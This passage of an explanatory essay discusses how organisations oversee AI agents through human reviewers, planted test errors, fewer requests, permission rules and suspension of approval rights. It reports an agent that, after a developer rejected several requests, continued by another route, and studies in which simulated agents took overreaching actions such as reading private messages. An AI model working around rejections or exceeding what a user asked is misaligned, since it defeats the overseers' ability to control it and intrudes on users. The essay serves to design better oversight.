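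Reviewers can also get a good result on a crude score by rejecting everything, so the log has to include the number of good actions they blocked. If a poor score leads directly to punishment, reviewers have a reason to hide real errors they discover later.

### Telling someone who can change the system

When a reviewer rejects a harmful action, the agent often tries something else. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued a different way, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

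Even that affects only one user's agent. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks across many outputs and can retrain or redesign the system. Each caught error should reach both the reviewer who handled it and someone responsible for systemic oversight.

In the worked example, suppose half of the real errors come from one fault, such as an agent that confuses test files with live ones. If engineers fix it, real errors fall from 10 a week to 5, and the number the reviewer misses falls from 3 to 1.5, even if the reviewer learns nothing. Training would have to cut the reviewer's miss rate from 30% to 15% to get the same result. The fix also helps all other reviewers, current and future.

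Engineers will need time to sort through the reports, many of which will concern one-off mistakes. The reviewer's employer may have bought the agent from another company and be unable to change it, but can still restrict what the agent has access to. As the agent improves, its remaining errors become rarer and so easier to miss, which makes planted errors more useful.

### Giving each person less to review

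A reviewer who spends two minutes on each of 200 actions a day needs six hours and 40 minutes. If a proper check takes five minutes and a person can concentrate on checking for five hours a day, one person can review 60 actions, so reviewing 200 takes four people. Many organisations would rather have one person rush the checks. In Anthropic's experiment, testers had become much worse at catching dangerous commands after 50 requests, which someone reviewing 200 actions a day reaches a quarter of the way through. The experiment doesn't show whether a break would have helped.

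A less demanding option is to ask overseers about fewer actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. However, overseers who get fewer requests won't necessarily answer them more carefully.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of the overreaching ones. When an automated reviewer handled routine actions and sent people the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, they approved 46% of the seven. A third group wrote their own rules in advance,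 then received about 11 requests each and approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

Most of the third group's rules (81%) told the agent to ask. The approval rates aren't quite comparable, because people who wrote "never" for a category didn't see requests in it. But even counting the actions the rules blocked, this group stopped only 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for people who decided on everything. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the third group, so the groups may have differed a little from the start.

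Better displays may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An organisation that cuts a reviewer's workload should therefore plant errors to find out whether the reviewer spends the extra time checking.

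### Suspending the right to approve

An organisation can also stop a reviewer from approving actions alone until the reviewer shows that they check them. Justice Salinger did something similar when he kept Morgan out of a Massachusetts lawsuit, but he had only Morgan's paperwork to judge by, whereas an employer can test the reviewer.

The pass mark should allow a few misses, because a good reviewer who misses 5% of errors has only a 21% chance of catching 30 planted errors in a row. If the employer allows up to three misses in 30, that reviewer passes 94% of the time, while one who misses 30% of errors passes about 1% of the time. The test can identify someone who is barely looking, although it can't separate people with similar miss rates, and it takes only a few weeks at the usual rate of planting.

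While a reviewer is suspended, someone else has to do their work, and a tired colleague may do it worse. Reviewers will also be most careful during the test, so the planted errors have to continue after they pass.

Suspension makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and permanent deletions. For these actions, every reviewer on the team should probably pass before the agent goes into use. If most reviewers fail, replacing them is unlikely to help. The organisation should stop the agent from taking those actions, or follow Green's advice and not use the agent.
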